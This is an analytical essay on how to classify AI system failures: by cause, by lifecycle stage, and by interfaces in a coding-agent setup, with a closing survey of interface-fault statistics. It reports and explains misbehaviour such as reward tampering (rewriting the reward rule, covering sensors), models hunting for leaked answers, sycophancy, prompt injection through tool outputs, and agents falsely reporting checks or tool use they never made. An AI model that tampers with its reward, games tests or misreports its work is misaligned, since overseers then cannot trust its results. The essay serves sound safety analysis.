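The mathematical picture is simple. Training picks values for a model's parameters by scoring its behaviour on training data. Two sets of values, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well on that data and behave differently on new data. The score can't distinguish between them, so which one the developer ends up with depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance. Shah and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization if three conditions hold in the new setting:

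- The model is still capable of the intended task, in the sense that someone could quickly tune it to do the task well.
- Its behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated 3D world earns rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visits them correctly, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always takes a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe them and still moved skilfully around obstacles. It had received rewards only for the correct order, so the specification was correct. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. This was a failure of capability, and it was less harmful because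 standing still earns no penalties.

Knowing the cause can point directly to a fix. In another simulation, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Shah and colleagues trained it in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In tests of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. The reward function was correct, since it gave the agent nothing for collecting shields. Training with episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

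The cause framing also suggests asking, before release, which other goals would have earned the same rewards. A model trained on coding tasks might learn to leave a tidy workspace instead of doing what the user needs, and the two could look identical in most training tasks.

### Disputed and combined causes

Causes are harder to establish outside a small simulation. *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), by Kenton, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, sorts published accounts of AI-caused existential catastrophe by technical cause and by the path to disaster. The technical causes are specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. In one account, by Michael Cohen and colleagues, an advanced agent takes control of the process that delivers its reward. *Clarifying AI X-risk* classes this as specification gaming. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* suggests it is more like goal misgeneralization, and *Superintelligent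 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also allows that reward tampering can be a kind of goal misgeneralization.

Both answers are defensible. If the specification is whatever number arrives through the reward channel, the agent has exploited a flaw in it. If the specification is what the designers meant the number to measure, and the number was accurate throughout training, the agent has learned the wrong goal from correct feedback. More facts about the event wouldn't settle which answer is right, because the disagreement is about what counts as the specification. The xterm flaw was hard to classify for the same reason, since its class changed with the point of view.

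Some causes become visible only after the failure. Until the misleading bot appeared, "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the other bot" predicted the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that learned to chop trees. While it was bad at chopping, faster chopping always earned more reward, so nothing in its early experience distinguished sustainable chopping from fast chopping. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees, and its rewards stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

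The company in the "clean up" example mostly can't apply the alignment categories. The model's developer may have rewarded tidy results even where the model should have asked first, which would be a flawed specification. Or the developer may have rewarded deletion only on test machines, where it was harmless, and the model then did the same on a live database. Only the developer has the training records that could show which explanation is right. The company can add a record count to the approval box without knowing the answer.

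Both explanations could also be true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that developers can specify a goal imperfectly and the model can then generalize it badly. Kenton and colleagues' own account of how a catastrophe would arise combines the two causes. Exploiting a reward arguably always requires both a loophole and a model able to find it. A list that allows only one cause per failure will leave out one of the two repairs.

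Alex Turner objects to the division itself. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he argues against a strategy of writing an objective that fully captures what people want and then getting the AI to care only about that objective. In his view, an objective's role in training is to shape the model, so it needn't express the developer's wishes directly, and an imperfect objective could still produce a well-behaved model. If he is right, "outer misalignment" is not by itself a cause of failure, and a list of every flawed objective will include many that do no harm.

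Lists of alignment failures also focus on the model and its training, so they tend to miss faults in the ordinary software around it. In the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues re-examined, for example, a content filter crashed an agent, and no learned goal was involved. The repository's "entity" attribute doesn't help much either, because it classifies risks by whose decision or action caused them, and a crash is hardly a decision.

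### Starting from lifecycle stages

A lifecycle analyst lists the steps in building and running a system and looks for faults that people could introduce at each. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021), by Harini Suresh and John Guttag, is the standard example. They distinguish seven sources of harm, which they call biases.

| Source | What goes wrong |
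|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe is unfair |
| Representation bias | The data contain too little about part of the population |
| Measurement bias | The recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the one that matters |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different treatment |
| Learning bias | Choices made in training widen differences in performance |
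| Evaluation bias | The test data don't resemble the people who will use the system |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its intended purpose |

Suresh and Guttag use a story about two engineers to show why the stage matters. One finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, so she collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague has a model that predicts how suitable job applicants are, and it rates women too low. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes because his training labels are biased human ratings. The harms are similar, but the first fault is in who the data cover and the second is in what the labels measure.

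The seven sources suit a model that makes predictions from a fixed set of data. None covers the stages of writing a harness, connecting tools or accumulating memories. "Deployment bias" is the only source that comes close to describing the "clean up" failure, and it fits poorly because the user used the agent for its intended purpose.

Newer schemes for generative AI extend the sequence. Gipiškis and colleagues begin their catalogue with model development, which they divide into data, training and fine-tuning, and continue with evaluation and, later, deployment. But they give attacks, agency and cybersecurity separate chapters and finish with a chapter on impacts. They acknowledge that the categories overlap and that evaluation can happen during development and after deployment. According to the newsletter Ninzaverse, *LLM Harms: A Taxonomy and Discussion* runs from the collection of training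 data to later uses in fields such as healthcare and finance. It draws on 200 studies and ten interviews with safety engineers and policymakers.

Stages are useful for assigning work because different people usually control them. For the coding agent, the model's developer controls training, the maker of the harness designs the approval box, and the company's administrator grants access to the database. Each can get a checklist of what they can change. This also helps regulators, who have to specify who must follow each rule. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue so that standards bodies could copy entries directly into technical standards.

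Sorting failures by lifecycle stage is difficult because a fault can arise at one stage and appear at another. The designer of the approval box left out the record count long before the user saw the box, so an analyst could file the failure under design or under operation. Slattery and colleagues found that a quarter of classified risks either occur both before and after deployment or have no clear timing. They add that developers now deploy, monitor, retrain and update models in continuing cycles, which makes "before" and "after" less meaningful.

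Memory makes the problem worse. The note about demo accounts went out of date because the sales team won new customers, which was good work and unrelated to the agent. No mistake at any stage of development produced this fault. An analyst could say that the memory store's designer should have planned for notes to expire, but that answer is much easier to find after the deletion.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues give another reason not to blame an early stage too quickly. In their incidents, what a person could notice, stop or undo depended on how much the agent did between points of human involvement. Somebody sets that amount at deployment, so the same model on the same task can fail in different ways at two companies. All 12 of their failure modes occurred at both low and high autonomy, but in different forms.

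A stage-by-stage review also tends to miss mismatched assumptions. The model's developer may assume a person will check every deletion, while the administrator assumes the model will ask whenever a request is vague. Both assumptions are reasonable, and each stage can pass its own review, but together the assumptions leave the database unprotected.

### Separating causes from harms

Gipiškis and colleagues criticize the MIT repository because its taxonomies are "not cleanly separated by cause and effect". The causal taxonomy should list causes and the domain taxonomy should list effects, but the domain called "AI system safety, failures and limitations" consists largely of causes of harm. They were writing about an earlier version, but the 2026 version still has this domain. Slattery and colleagues say that the domain taxonomy covers hazards as well as harms and that some risks span several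 domains, but the overlap still complicates counting. For example, a medical model that works badly for one ethnic group is one problem but belongs under both "unequal performance across groups" and "lack of capability or robustness".

Other lists have the same defect. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) points to a Microsoft taxonomy that counts "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm and to a paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that counts security breaches as one. An inadequate fail-safe is a fault, and a breach is a failure that might not hurt anyone. Bryan and colleagues list "agent misalignment" as an effect, while alignment researchers treat it as a cause of catastrophe.

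To separate the two, Gipiškis and colleagues propose one taxonomy for harms and another for risk sources, meaning anything that can give rise to risk alone or in combination. The harms divide into direct ones, such as damage to infrastructure or violations of privacy, and negative externalities. They describe each risk source by several independent attributes:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, partially intentional |
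| Entity | Human, AI, a combination |
| Failure dynamics | Isolated failure, system failure |
| Technical attributes | A capability the AI has, or an inadequacy |
| Stage of emergence | Before or after deployment |

"Failure dynamics" is the most useful addition. In an isolated failure, the harm matches what went wrong, as when a model that produces false statements misinforms people. In a system failure, the harm comes from how components interact. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, a brief stock market collapse caused partly by interactions between trading algorithms. Each of those algorithms was working as intended, so a search for a defective one would have found nothing. The "clean up" failure is also a system failure, since the note, the vague request and the approval box together caused the damage.

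The proposed separation is an improvement, but it is incomplete because the taxonomy of harms includes cyberattacks, deception and manipulation, which are acts that lead to harm. Gipiškis and colleagues also concede that capability and inadequacy can be hard to tell apart, since a false statement can reflect either an ability to produce fiction or a lack of accuracy.

Some overlap between causes and effects is unavoidable, because dependability theory treats one system's failure as a fault for the next. A cyberattack that locks a hospital's records is an effect for the company whose model wrote the malicious code, but for the hospital it is the cause of cancelled operations. An author must decide whose boundary the list describes before separating causes from effects, and should state that choice at the top.

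Gipiškis and colleagues conclude that no way of organizing risk sources is obviously best and that a complete list matters more than a well-organized one. This is good advice for someone using an existing long list as a checklist. But when someone is still writing the list, its organization determines which questions they ask, and so affects how complete the list will be.

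## Drawing the interfaces of an AI system

To organize failure modes by interface, an analyst draws a diagram of the system with an arrow for each interface, then asks what could go wrong at each arrow. The analyst won't ask about an interface missing from the diagram, so the quality of the list of failure modes depends heavily on the diagram.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a method of this kind for people who work alongside an autonomous machine. The analyst draws the activities in order, with a lane for each participant, and marks every arrow between a person and the machine. The analyst then applies general failure modes to each marked arrow, adapts them to the application, and traces each failure to its causes and effects. In an invented example, an AI recommends landing sequences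 to air traffic controllers, and one failure is that a controller can't understand a recommendation in time. The controller may then start to ignore the AI or accept its recommendations without understanding them.

Larwood and colleagues mark only the arrows between people and machines. The procedure below also marks the arrows between two pieces of software.

### The procedure

1. List the parts, including people, outside services and anything the system can change. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents, has a useful checklist. The model's context can include prompts, tool descriptions, retrieved documents, files, memory and messages from other agents. The computer it runs on has files, credentials, running processes and connections to outside destinations.
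2. Draw an arrow for everything that passes from one part to another, with a separate arrow for each direction. Following one request from start to finish is a good way to begin.
3. Answer six questions about each arrow: what passes, in what form, with what meaning, on whose authority, when, and how the sender learns that it arrived. Write "unknown" if nobody can answer.

Applied to the approval request in the "clean up" example, the questions look like this:

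| Entry | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What passes? | A command and a request for a yes or no |
| Form | In what format? | A box showing the command's text |
| Meaning | What does each side take it to mean? | For the harness, "may this command run?"; for a tired user, "may the work continue?" |
| Authority | Who may send it, and what does the reply permit? | A yes permits the deletion, but nobody has recorded whether this user may delete customer records |
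| Timing | When does it pass, and how often? | Before the command runs, as the forty-first request that day |
| Confirmation | How does the sender learn that it arrived? | A click, which doesn't show that the user read the command |

These answers are easier to write once somebody has described the accident. Without that description, an analyst would probably leave several entries as "unknown", which is still useful. Elmqvist and Nadjm-Tehrani do this in *Tool Support for Incremental Failure Mode and Effects Analysis of Component-Based Systems*, an automated analysis of an aircraft's hydraulic leak detector. Their software works out which wrong inputs each component can tolerate and what assumptions about neighbouring components this requires. If the software has no such result for a fault, it enters "Unknown" as the effect, so engineers know they must examine that fault another way.

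Form and meaning need separate entries because a message can be right in one and wrong in the other. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 255 bugs in which the failure depended on both what a model wrote and how the harness handled it. In one, a session of Google's coding agent Gemini-CLI broke because the number of tool results in its history didn't match the number of tool calls. Every later prompt returned the same error, so the user could not continue.

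Authority needs its own entry because the right to deliver a message differs from the right to approve the requested action. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws three separate diagrams of a team of agents: who can send messages to whom, whose approval each action needs, and who can ask a tool to act. An agent that passes on a signed approval for a $100 expense claim may have no right to sign one itself. In trials where the proof of approval was invalid, two models requested the protected action 52.1% and 54.2% of the time. A fixed check at the tool blocked all of these requests. But the check verifies only the signatures, not whether the claim is true, so in a separate test a false claim with valid signatures could pass.

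The confirmation entry covers failures that nobody notices. In 108 of the 255 bugs, the agent appeared to run normally and produced a wrong result without any warning. OpenAI's Codex gave one user a fluent account of opening the browser's developer tools and checking the network traffic. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. The user could see only the model's account. Sending the user the tool log, drawn as an arrow from the harness to the user, would have exposed the discrepancy.

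### Eight interfaces of the coding agent

The coding agent has eight interfaces, each with arrows in both directions.

| No. | Between | What passes | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer and model | Training data and rewards; evaluation results | The reward counts passed tests, including those passed by cheating |
| 2 | User and harness | Requests; reports | The agent reports checks it never ran |
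| 3 | Harness and model | Prompts; tool requests and final messages | A shortened history leaves out edits the agent has already made |
| 4 | Harness and tools | Commands; results | A tool returns a plausible wrong value |
| 5 | Harness and memory | Notes to save; notes fetched | A note is months out of date |
| 6 | Agent and helper agent | Subtasks and background; results | The helper takes on the whole job instead of its part |
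| 7 | Approver and agent | Requests for approval; approvals and refusals | The approval box omits the number of records |
| 8 | Tools and the outside world | Changes to live data and services; readings of their state | A deletion removes paying customers' records |

The examples for interfaces 3 and 6 come from Codex bugs that Chen and colleagues describe. In one, after the agent had edited several files, the harness replaced its long history with a short summary that didn't mention the edits. The agent then made a new plan and waited for the user. In the other, a helper received its parent's history along with instructions to treat the next message as its own task. It ignored those instructions, acted as a second coordinator and started its own helpers. This was a failure of meaning, because the helper received all the necessary text but took somebody else's instructions as its own.

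The user appears at both interface 2 and interface 7 because a request and an approval carry different authority. A user who types "Clean up the test data" is asking for an outcome, while a user who clicks the approval box is permitting a particular command. Separating the two interfaces also keeps the diagram usable if another person or an automated classifier takes over approvals. At interface 7, "agent" means the harness and model together, since the model proposes the command and the harness displays it.

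Authority is also unclear at interface 6. *ToolMinimize* (2026), which concerns privacy in tool calls, points out that the user has consented only to the first agent's practices, not those of any agent it delegates to. The first agent therefore can't assume it may share everything the user told it with those other agents.

The "clean up" failure involves six of the eight interfaces. The request enters at interface 2, the note arrives through 5, and the model's command leaves through 3. The user approves it at 7, the harness sends it to the database at 4, and the records disappear at 8. The success message then returns through 4 and 3, and the user reads the report at 2. The developer and the helper agent play no part in the run, although the developer's earlier training of the model may have shaped the command.

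### Alignment problems as interface failures

Several well-known alignment problems fit these eight interfaces reasonably well, though none fits as neatly as a missing record count.

A misspecified reward is a failure of meaning at interface 1. The developer sends the model a number that is supposed to stand for "solved the task" but stands for something narrower. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, studied coding models whose training rewards passing a set of tests. He gave models hard problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out. Gui attributes this shortcut to training environments that did leak answers. If he is right, interface 1 had two faults: the reward stood for something narrower than the developer thought, and an unintended channel carried answers to the model. He observed the behaviour directly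 but only inferred its origin in training.

Evaluation results cross interface 1 in the other direction, and this transfer can also fail. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before launch, the automated evaluations looked good and trial users liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, a gap that a diagram would show as an arrow with nothing on it. OpenAI launched the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

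Sycophancy reaches the user at interface 2, as a report that agrees with them when it should correct them, but its sources are elsewhere. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for pressure towards agreement at three points and counted agreement as a fault only when the context called for correction.

| Source of pressure | Interface | Finding |
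|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of pairs of responses | 1 | The preferred response was more often the more agreeable one, by a margin of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points in three datasets; agreement was often appropriate |
| Scoring instructions for an automated judge | 1 | Instructions that stressed values such as empathy raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points compared with instructions that played them down |
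| A profile of the user placed just before the question | 5, then 3 | Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points across 14 models |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because in the judge experiment researchers trained one small model on values they had selected for their likely effect. But the profile result matters for anyone who deploys an agent, because a company can change what its harness puts in a prompt without retraining the model. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more turns and more opportunities for revision also increase sycophancy. When users pressed false claims, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Listing sycophancy only under interface 2 would therefore leave out most of the places where somebody could reduce it.

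In prompt injection, text that should count only as data works as an instruction. A web page or document enters through a tool at interface 4, the harness copies it into the prompt at interface 3, and the model follows the instructions in it. The content and form of the message can be normal, so the fault is in its authority. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes a database command. He explains that programmers can fix SQL injection by marking which parts of a query are data, but a language model has no such separation and only predicts the next piece of text. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted helper that an outsider can always trick into misusing its powers.

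Labels in the prompt don't solve the problem. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that writing style outweighs the label the harness attaches. The boundary on the analyst's diagram is therefore largely absent inside the model, even though it exists in the harness. The authority entry at interface 3 records what the designer wants, and something else has to enforce it. The natural place to enforce it is interface 4, where ordinary software can refuse a command regardless of how the model represents its source. Even a check there would not have saved the customer records in the "clean up" example, because the command had genuine approval.

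### Causal influence diagrams

Alignment researchers draw arrows more formally in causal influence diagrams. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to find the channels through which an agent could interfere with its own reward. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for the reward it tries to maximize, and a circle for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

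Their example is an agent on a grid that pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. At each time step *t* it should receive

R_t = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area)

An agent has a reason to influence something if it can and if the change would raise its reward. On the diagram, both conditions can hold only if the thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. The example has three such paths.

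| Path | What the agent does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Action → state of the world → reward | Pushes diamonds into the goal area | Intended |
| Action → reward function → reward | Changes the rule so that rocks also earn points | Tampering with the reward function |
| Action → sensors → observation → reward | Covers its camera with pictures of diamonds | Tampering with the reward function's input |

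Each kind of tampering needs its own fix. To protect the reward function, designers can have the agent judge every plan by its current function, so that it gains nothing from a future change to that function. But if the agent expects its later self to follow the changed function, it has an incentive to preserve the current one, even when the user wants to correct it. Everitt and colleagues remove that incentive by having the agent plan as if it would choose all its later actions under the current function. To protect the input, they suggest basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation, provided that the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

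The diagram can only rule incentives out. If no path exists, the agent has no reason to influence that part of the system. If a path does exist, the agent may have a reason, but the effect could also be zero. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on text versions of similar grid worlds, including one where an agent can make tomatoes look watered without watering them. In that world, GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the reward it could observe and 3.41 on the hidden measure of real success, which is what exploiting the observation channel would produce. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had the same channel available and scored 5.01 on both. The prompts didn't explain the goal, so confusion may explain part of the poor performance.

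In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the diagrams to design a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over many steps, so an agent can gain from an early action that corrupts a later evaluation. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards. They tested it on a language model that first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. By design, the agent can still gain by persuading the overseer that an action is good.

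For the coding agent, the equivalent check during training is whether the shell can reach the files that determine the agent's score. That path would not appear in a diagram with only interface 1, between developer and model, because it runs from the model through interfaces 3, 4 and 8 and back to the reward. An analyst who reviews each arrow separately can miss reward tampering, which becomes visible when the arrows are followed as a loop.

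### Failures that no single crossing contains

Goal misgeneralization is the clearest problem for the interface framing. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent received correct rewards and accurate observations, but the wrong goal still formed inside the model.

The training data crossed interface 1 and never included an unreliable bot, but a training set leaves out countless things, and the arrow doesn't show which omission will matter. An interface analysis is therefore a poor way to predict what the model has learned, though it can still identify where to stop the resulting behaviour, for instance by blocking a harmful command at interface 4.

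*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) keeps a separate class for errors that arise inside the model even when the prompt is correct. Anyone listing interfaces similarly needs to ask what each part could do wrong when all its inputs are right. That question is about causes, so organizing failures by interface has to draw partly on organizing them by cause.

Failures that originate in the model or its training may be more common than public records suggest. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compared failures described in research papers with failures reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It traced 30.2% of the failures in the papers to the model and its training, but only 6.0% of those on GitHub. Li and colleagues caution that the gap may reflect what researchers and programmers can each observe. A programmer can see a failed tool call but not the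 training run behind it.

Slow social harm is also difficult, but for a different reason: a thousand flattering replies can change how a person makes decisions even if each one is harmless. In a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how users' interactions develop over time. A study by Myra Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), reports that sycophantic AI promotes dependence. The timing entry can include this build-up if the analyst asks what effect a message has the thousandth time as well as the first. The same question applies to the forty earlier approvals in the "clean up" example.

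This answer works for harms to people who use the system but is little help with harms to anyone else. When a company dismisses staff because an agent does its job well, or a data centre damages the environment, every message may be correct. An analyst could draw an arrow from the agent's output to the labour market, but would think to do so only after considering unemployment as a harm.

One fault can also cause failures at several interfaces at once. Suppose the main agent, its helper and an automated approver all use the same model. If that model wrongly treats demo accounts as disposable, the main agent will write the command, the helper will repeat it and the approver will approve it. All three crossings would fail, even though they look like independent checks. Elmqvist and Nadjm-Tehrani's software covers pairs of faults but doesn't handle common causes, and an analyst who works arrow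 by arrow is likely to miss them too. One remedy is to mark on the diagram which parts share a model, supplier or data source.

### Missing arrows and movable boundaries

A diagram makes an assumption wherever it leaves out an arrow. Everitt and colleagues are unusually explicit about their assumptions. Their proof that an agent won't want to change its reward function assumes, among other things, that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, the agent may gain by changing it to persuade them that it will cooperate. They remark that such assumptions would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the related point that this kind of analysis is descriptive, because it derives incentives from a given causal diagram. It can't show whether the diagram is right.

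Counting pairs of parts can reveal some missing arrows. The coding agent has eight parts, which make 28 pairs: the developer, the model, the harness, the tools, the memory store, the helper agent, the user and the outside world. The eight interfaces cover only seven of these pairs, because the user is also the approver. For each of the other 21, leaving out an arrow means claiming that nothing passes directly between the two parts, and that claim can be tested.

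The pair of tools and memory store is a good example. If the store keeps its notes in ordinary files, the shell can probably edit them, and text from a downloaded document could become a permanent note. The pair of memory store and outside world has the opposite problem. There should have been an arrow carrying the sales team's changes to the note about demo accounts, but there was none. The exercise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because it can't reveal a part that nobody listed.

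The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries, and published designs disagree. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) puts the harness and tools inside the trusted area and the model outside it, as an untrusted reader of text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, counts the model's weights and system prompt among the parts whose compromise would undermine security, but still requires checks on the model's output. *AgentKernel* (2026) protects the model and its memory together and treats the user's instructions as untrusted by default, whereas *ToolMinimize* trusts the user-to-agent interface.

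These choices would change how someone reviewed the "clean up" example. Under *AgentKernel*'s boundaries, the user's vague request crosses into the protected core and needs a check. The outdated note is already inside the core, so an analyst who examines only boundary crossings could miss it. Ownership can also affect where a boundary is drawn. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), which analyses a robot controlled by a language model, the model runs on an outside cloud service, so every prompt and reply crosses a boundary. If the designers had run the model on their own server, the same messages might not have counted as boundary crossings, even though they could be just as wrong.

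Written rules help people agree on a boundary. In Li and colleagues' early trials, agreement reached a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between classes were unclear. After they refined the rules, two people reached 0.71 on whether a GitHub failure came from the agent, from outside conditions or from both. For example, a failed tool call is attributed to the agent if the agent supplied a wrong argument, and to outside conditions if the service was down. But under these rules, raters choose the main source, and the final count put only 10 of 1,196 GitHub failures under "both". That seems low for systems in which a bad tool result so often does damage only because the agent fails to check it. Chen and colleagues found the same tension in bug discussions, where users often asked for safeguards in the harness and developers sometimes blamed the model.

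When an analyst uses the diagram to search for failure modes, the safest policy is to draw every flow between parts, including flows inside a trusted area, and mark trust boundaries on top. Moving a boundary then changes the order in which people review the flows but doesn't delete any of them.

### Whether completeness means much

Defenders of the framing can answer all these objections with the theoretical argument that every harmful effect must cross some boundary. A misgeneralized goal has no effect until the model sends a command, flattery has to reach a user, and electricity has to reach a data centre. If the diagram includes the outside world, any harm to that world must pass along at least one of its arrows.

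The reply is correct but proves very little, because it holds by definition, however badly someone has drawn the inside of the system. It is true even of a diagram with two parts, "system" and "world", and one arrow in each direction. Every failure that affects anyone crosses one of those arrows, but the diagram doesn't help an analyst find any of those failures. Useful questions come from details such as the memory store or the approval box, and an analyst can leave such details out.

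A stronger kind of completeness is possible if the signals are simple. Elmqvist and Nadjm-Tehrani analysed a hydraulic system from the Gripen fighter aircraft with 18 input signals that can each be only on or off. Each signal can therefore be wrong in only one way at any moment, and software can check every fault on its own and every pair of faults. The analysis is complete for that diagram and that kind of fault. Most of the coding agent's arrows carry text, which can be wrong in unlimited ways, so an analyst can examine every arrow but can't list everything that might go wrong there.

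An arrow is informative when it comes with a question that somebody can answer by looking at the design. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reinterprets its five categories of threat as five boundaries and attaches a yes-or-no question to each. Where text enters the prompt, the question is whether the text is safe to place among trusted instructions. Where an action reaches a file, the question is whether the action stays within its permitted area. A reviewer can find the code that answers each of these questions, or find that there is none, but can't check "Does harm cross here?" in the same way.

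The interface framing therefore lists every place to look for failures on a given diagram, but it doesn't list every failure. This is still more than a list of harms offers, but the advantage matters only if a good share of real failures happen at those places, and that depends on evidence about real systems.

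## How many failures occur at interfaces

Published figures for the share of faults at interfaces range from 8.4% to 68%. The researchers counted different things as interfaces and started from different collections of faults. The older studies count defects found while testing ordinary software, while the newer ones count bug reports or public incidents involving AI agents.

### Ordinary software

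Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, surveyed programmers at AT&T about one release of a system with at least a million lines of code. They classed 49% of the design and coding faults as interface faults and the rest as implementation faults. They also cite two earlier figures for interface faults: 39%, which Basili and Perricone found in a medium-sized system during its first development, and 68%, which Perry and Evangelist found in a large real-time system.

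All three teams defined an interface fault as one "associated with structures existing outside the module's local environment but which the module used". A module is a separately written part of a program. It has an interface fault if it misreads a table that another module maintains, but an implementation fault if it adds up its own numbers wrongly.

Applying the definition still takes judgment. Perry and Stieg did not ask programmers whether a fault was at an interface. They asked them to pick one of 22 fault types, and afterwards assigned six types to implementation and the other 16 to interfaces. They call this division rough, and some of the choices are debatable. "Error handling" and "static data design" count as interface types, for instance. Regrouping their published percentages gives very different totals:

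| Types counted as interface faults | Share of design and coding faults |
|---|---|
| Badly structured interfaces; broken rules for communication between processes | 12% |
| The above, plus unexpected dependencies, unknown interactions and inadequate functions outside the module | 24% |
| The above, plus clashes with other programmers' changes | 33% |
| All 16 types that Perry and Stieg chose | 49% |
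| All 16, plus badly structured or incomprehensible code | 57% |

Even the figure in the last row may be too low. The most common type, at 25%, was inadequate functionality "within the module or subsystem", which counts as implementation. A subsystem can contain many modules, so some of those faults may have been at the interfaces between them.

Interface faults took longer to fix, on average, than other faults. When Perry and Stieg weighted each fault by repair time, the interface share rose from 49% to 56%. By their weights, a badly structured interface took about six days to fix and a slip in low-level logic took about two and a half. But badly structured code, which they class as an implementation fault, took nine days.

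The split was most lopsided for faults that programmers blamed on incomplete or omitted requirements, 79.6% of which were interface faults. This makes sense, since someone who doesn't know what the rest of the system needs will probably get the connection to it wrong. However, such requirements caused only 5.4% of all faults. Incomplete or omitted design caused a quarter of all faults, and those were divided almost evenly between interface and implementation faults.

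The survey has serious limits, most of which Perry and Stieg state themselves. About 68% of the questionnaires came back, which matches the earlier 68% only by coincidence. Management insisted that answers be voluntary and anonymous and allowed no manual checks, so nobody could verify them. Programmers answered between one and nine months after the repair. The tracking system also recorded faults only from the testing phases onward. By then programmers had reviewed the code and tested small units separately, which probably removed many faults inside single modules and so raised the interface share. Perry also had an interest in the result because he had developed a tool for managing interfaces, though the new figure came out well below the earlier 68%, which is mildly reassuring.

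The in-depth survey also left out most problem reports. In 15.9% of all reports, there was no defect and the user had misunderstood an interface or a function. An analyst who counts the interface between a system and its users would want to include many of those reports.

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, studied errors that testers found in the software of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz sorted the faults behind them into four classes:

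- behavioural faults, where a function exists but works incorrectly
- operating faults, where a necessary operation is missing
- conditional faults, usually a wrong value for a limit or condition
- interface faults, where the software interacts incorrectly with other components

Behavioural faults made up 52% of the total on Voyager and 47% on Galileo, so interface faults can't have exceeded about half on either spacecraft. The count again depends on where the boundaries between classes are drawn. A typical operating fault was a missing check on whether the data entering a module were reasonable, which anyone working from a diagram of arrows would put at an interface.

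Lutz also traced each fault back to a human mistake, and then to a weakness in how people worked. Safety-related interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other teams, often the systems engineers. The other three classes of fault came mainly from misunderstood requirements. But requirements also pass between groups of people, so if the boundary between engineers and programmers counts as an interface, a large share of those faults are interface faults too.

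### Bugs in AI agents

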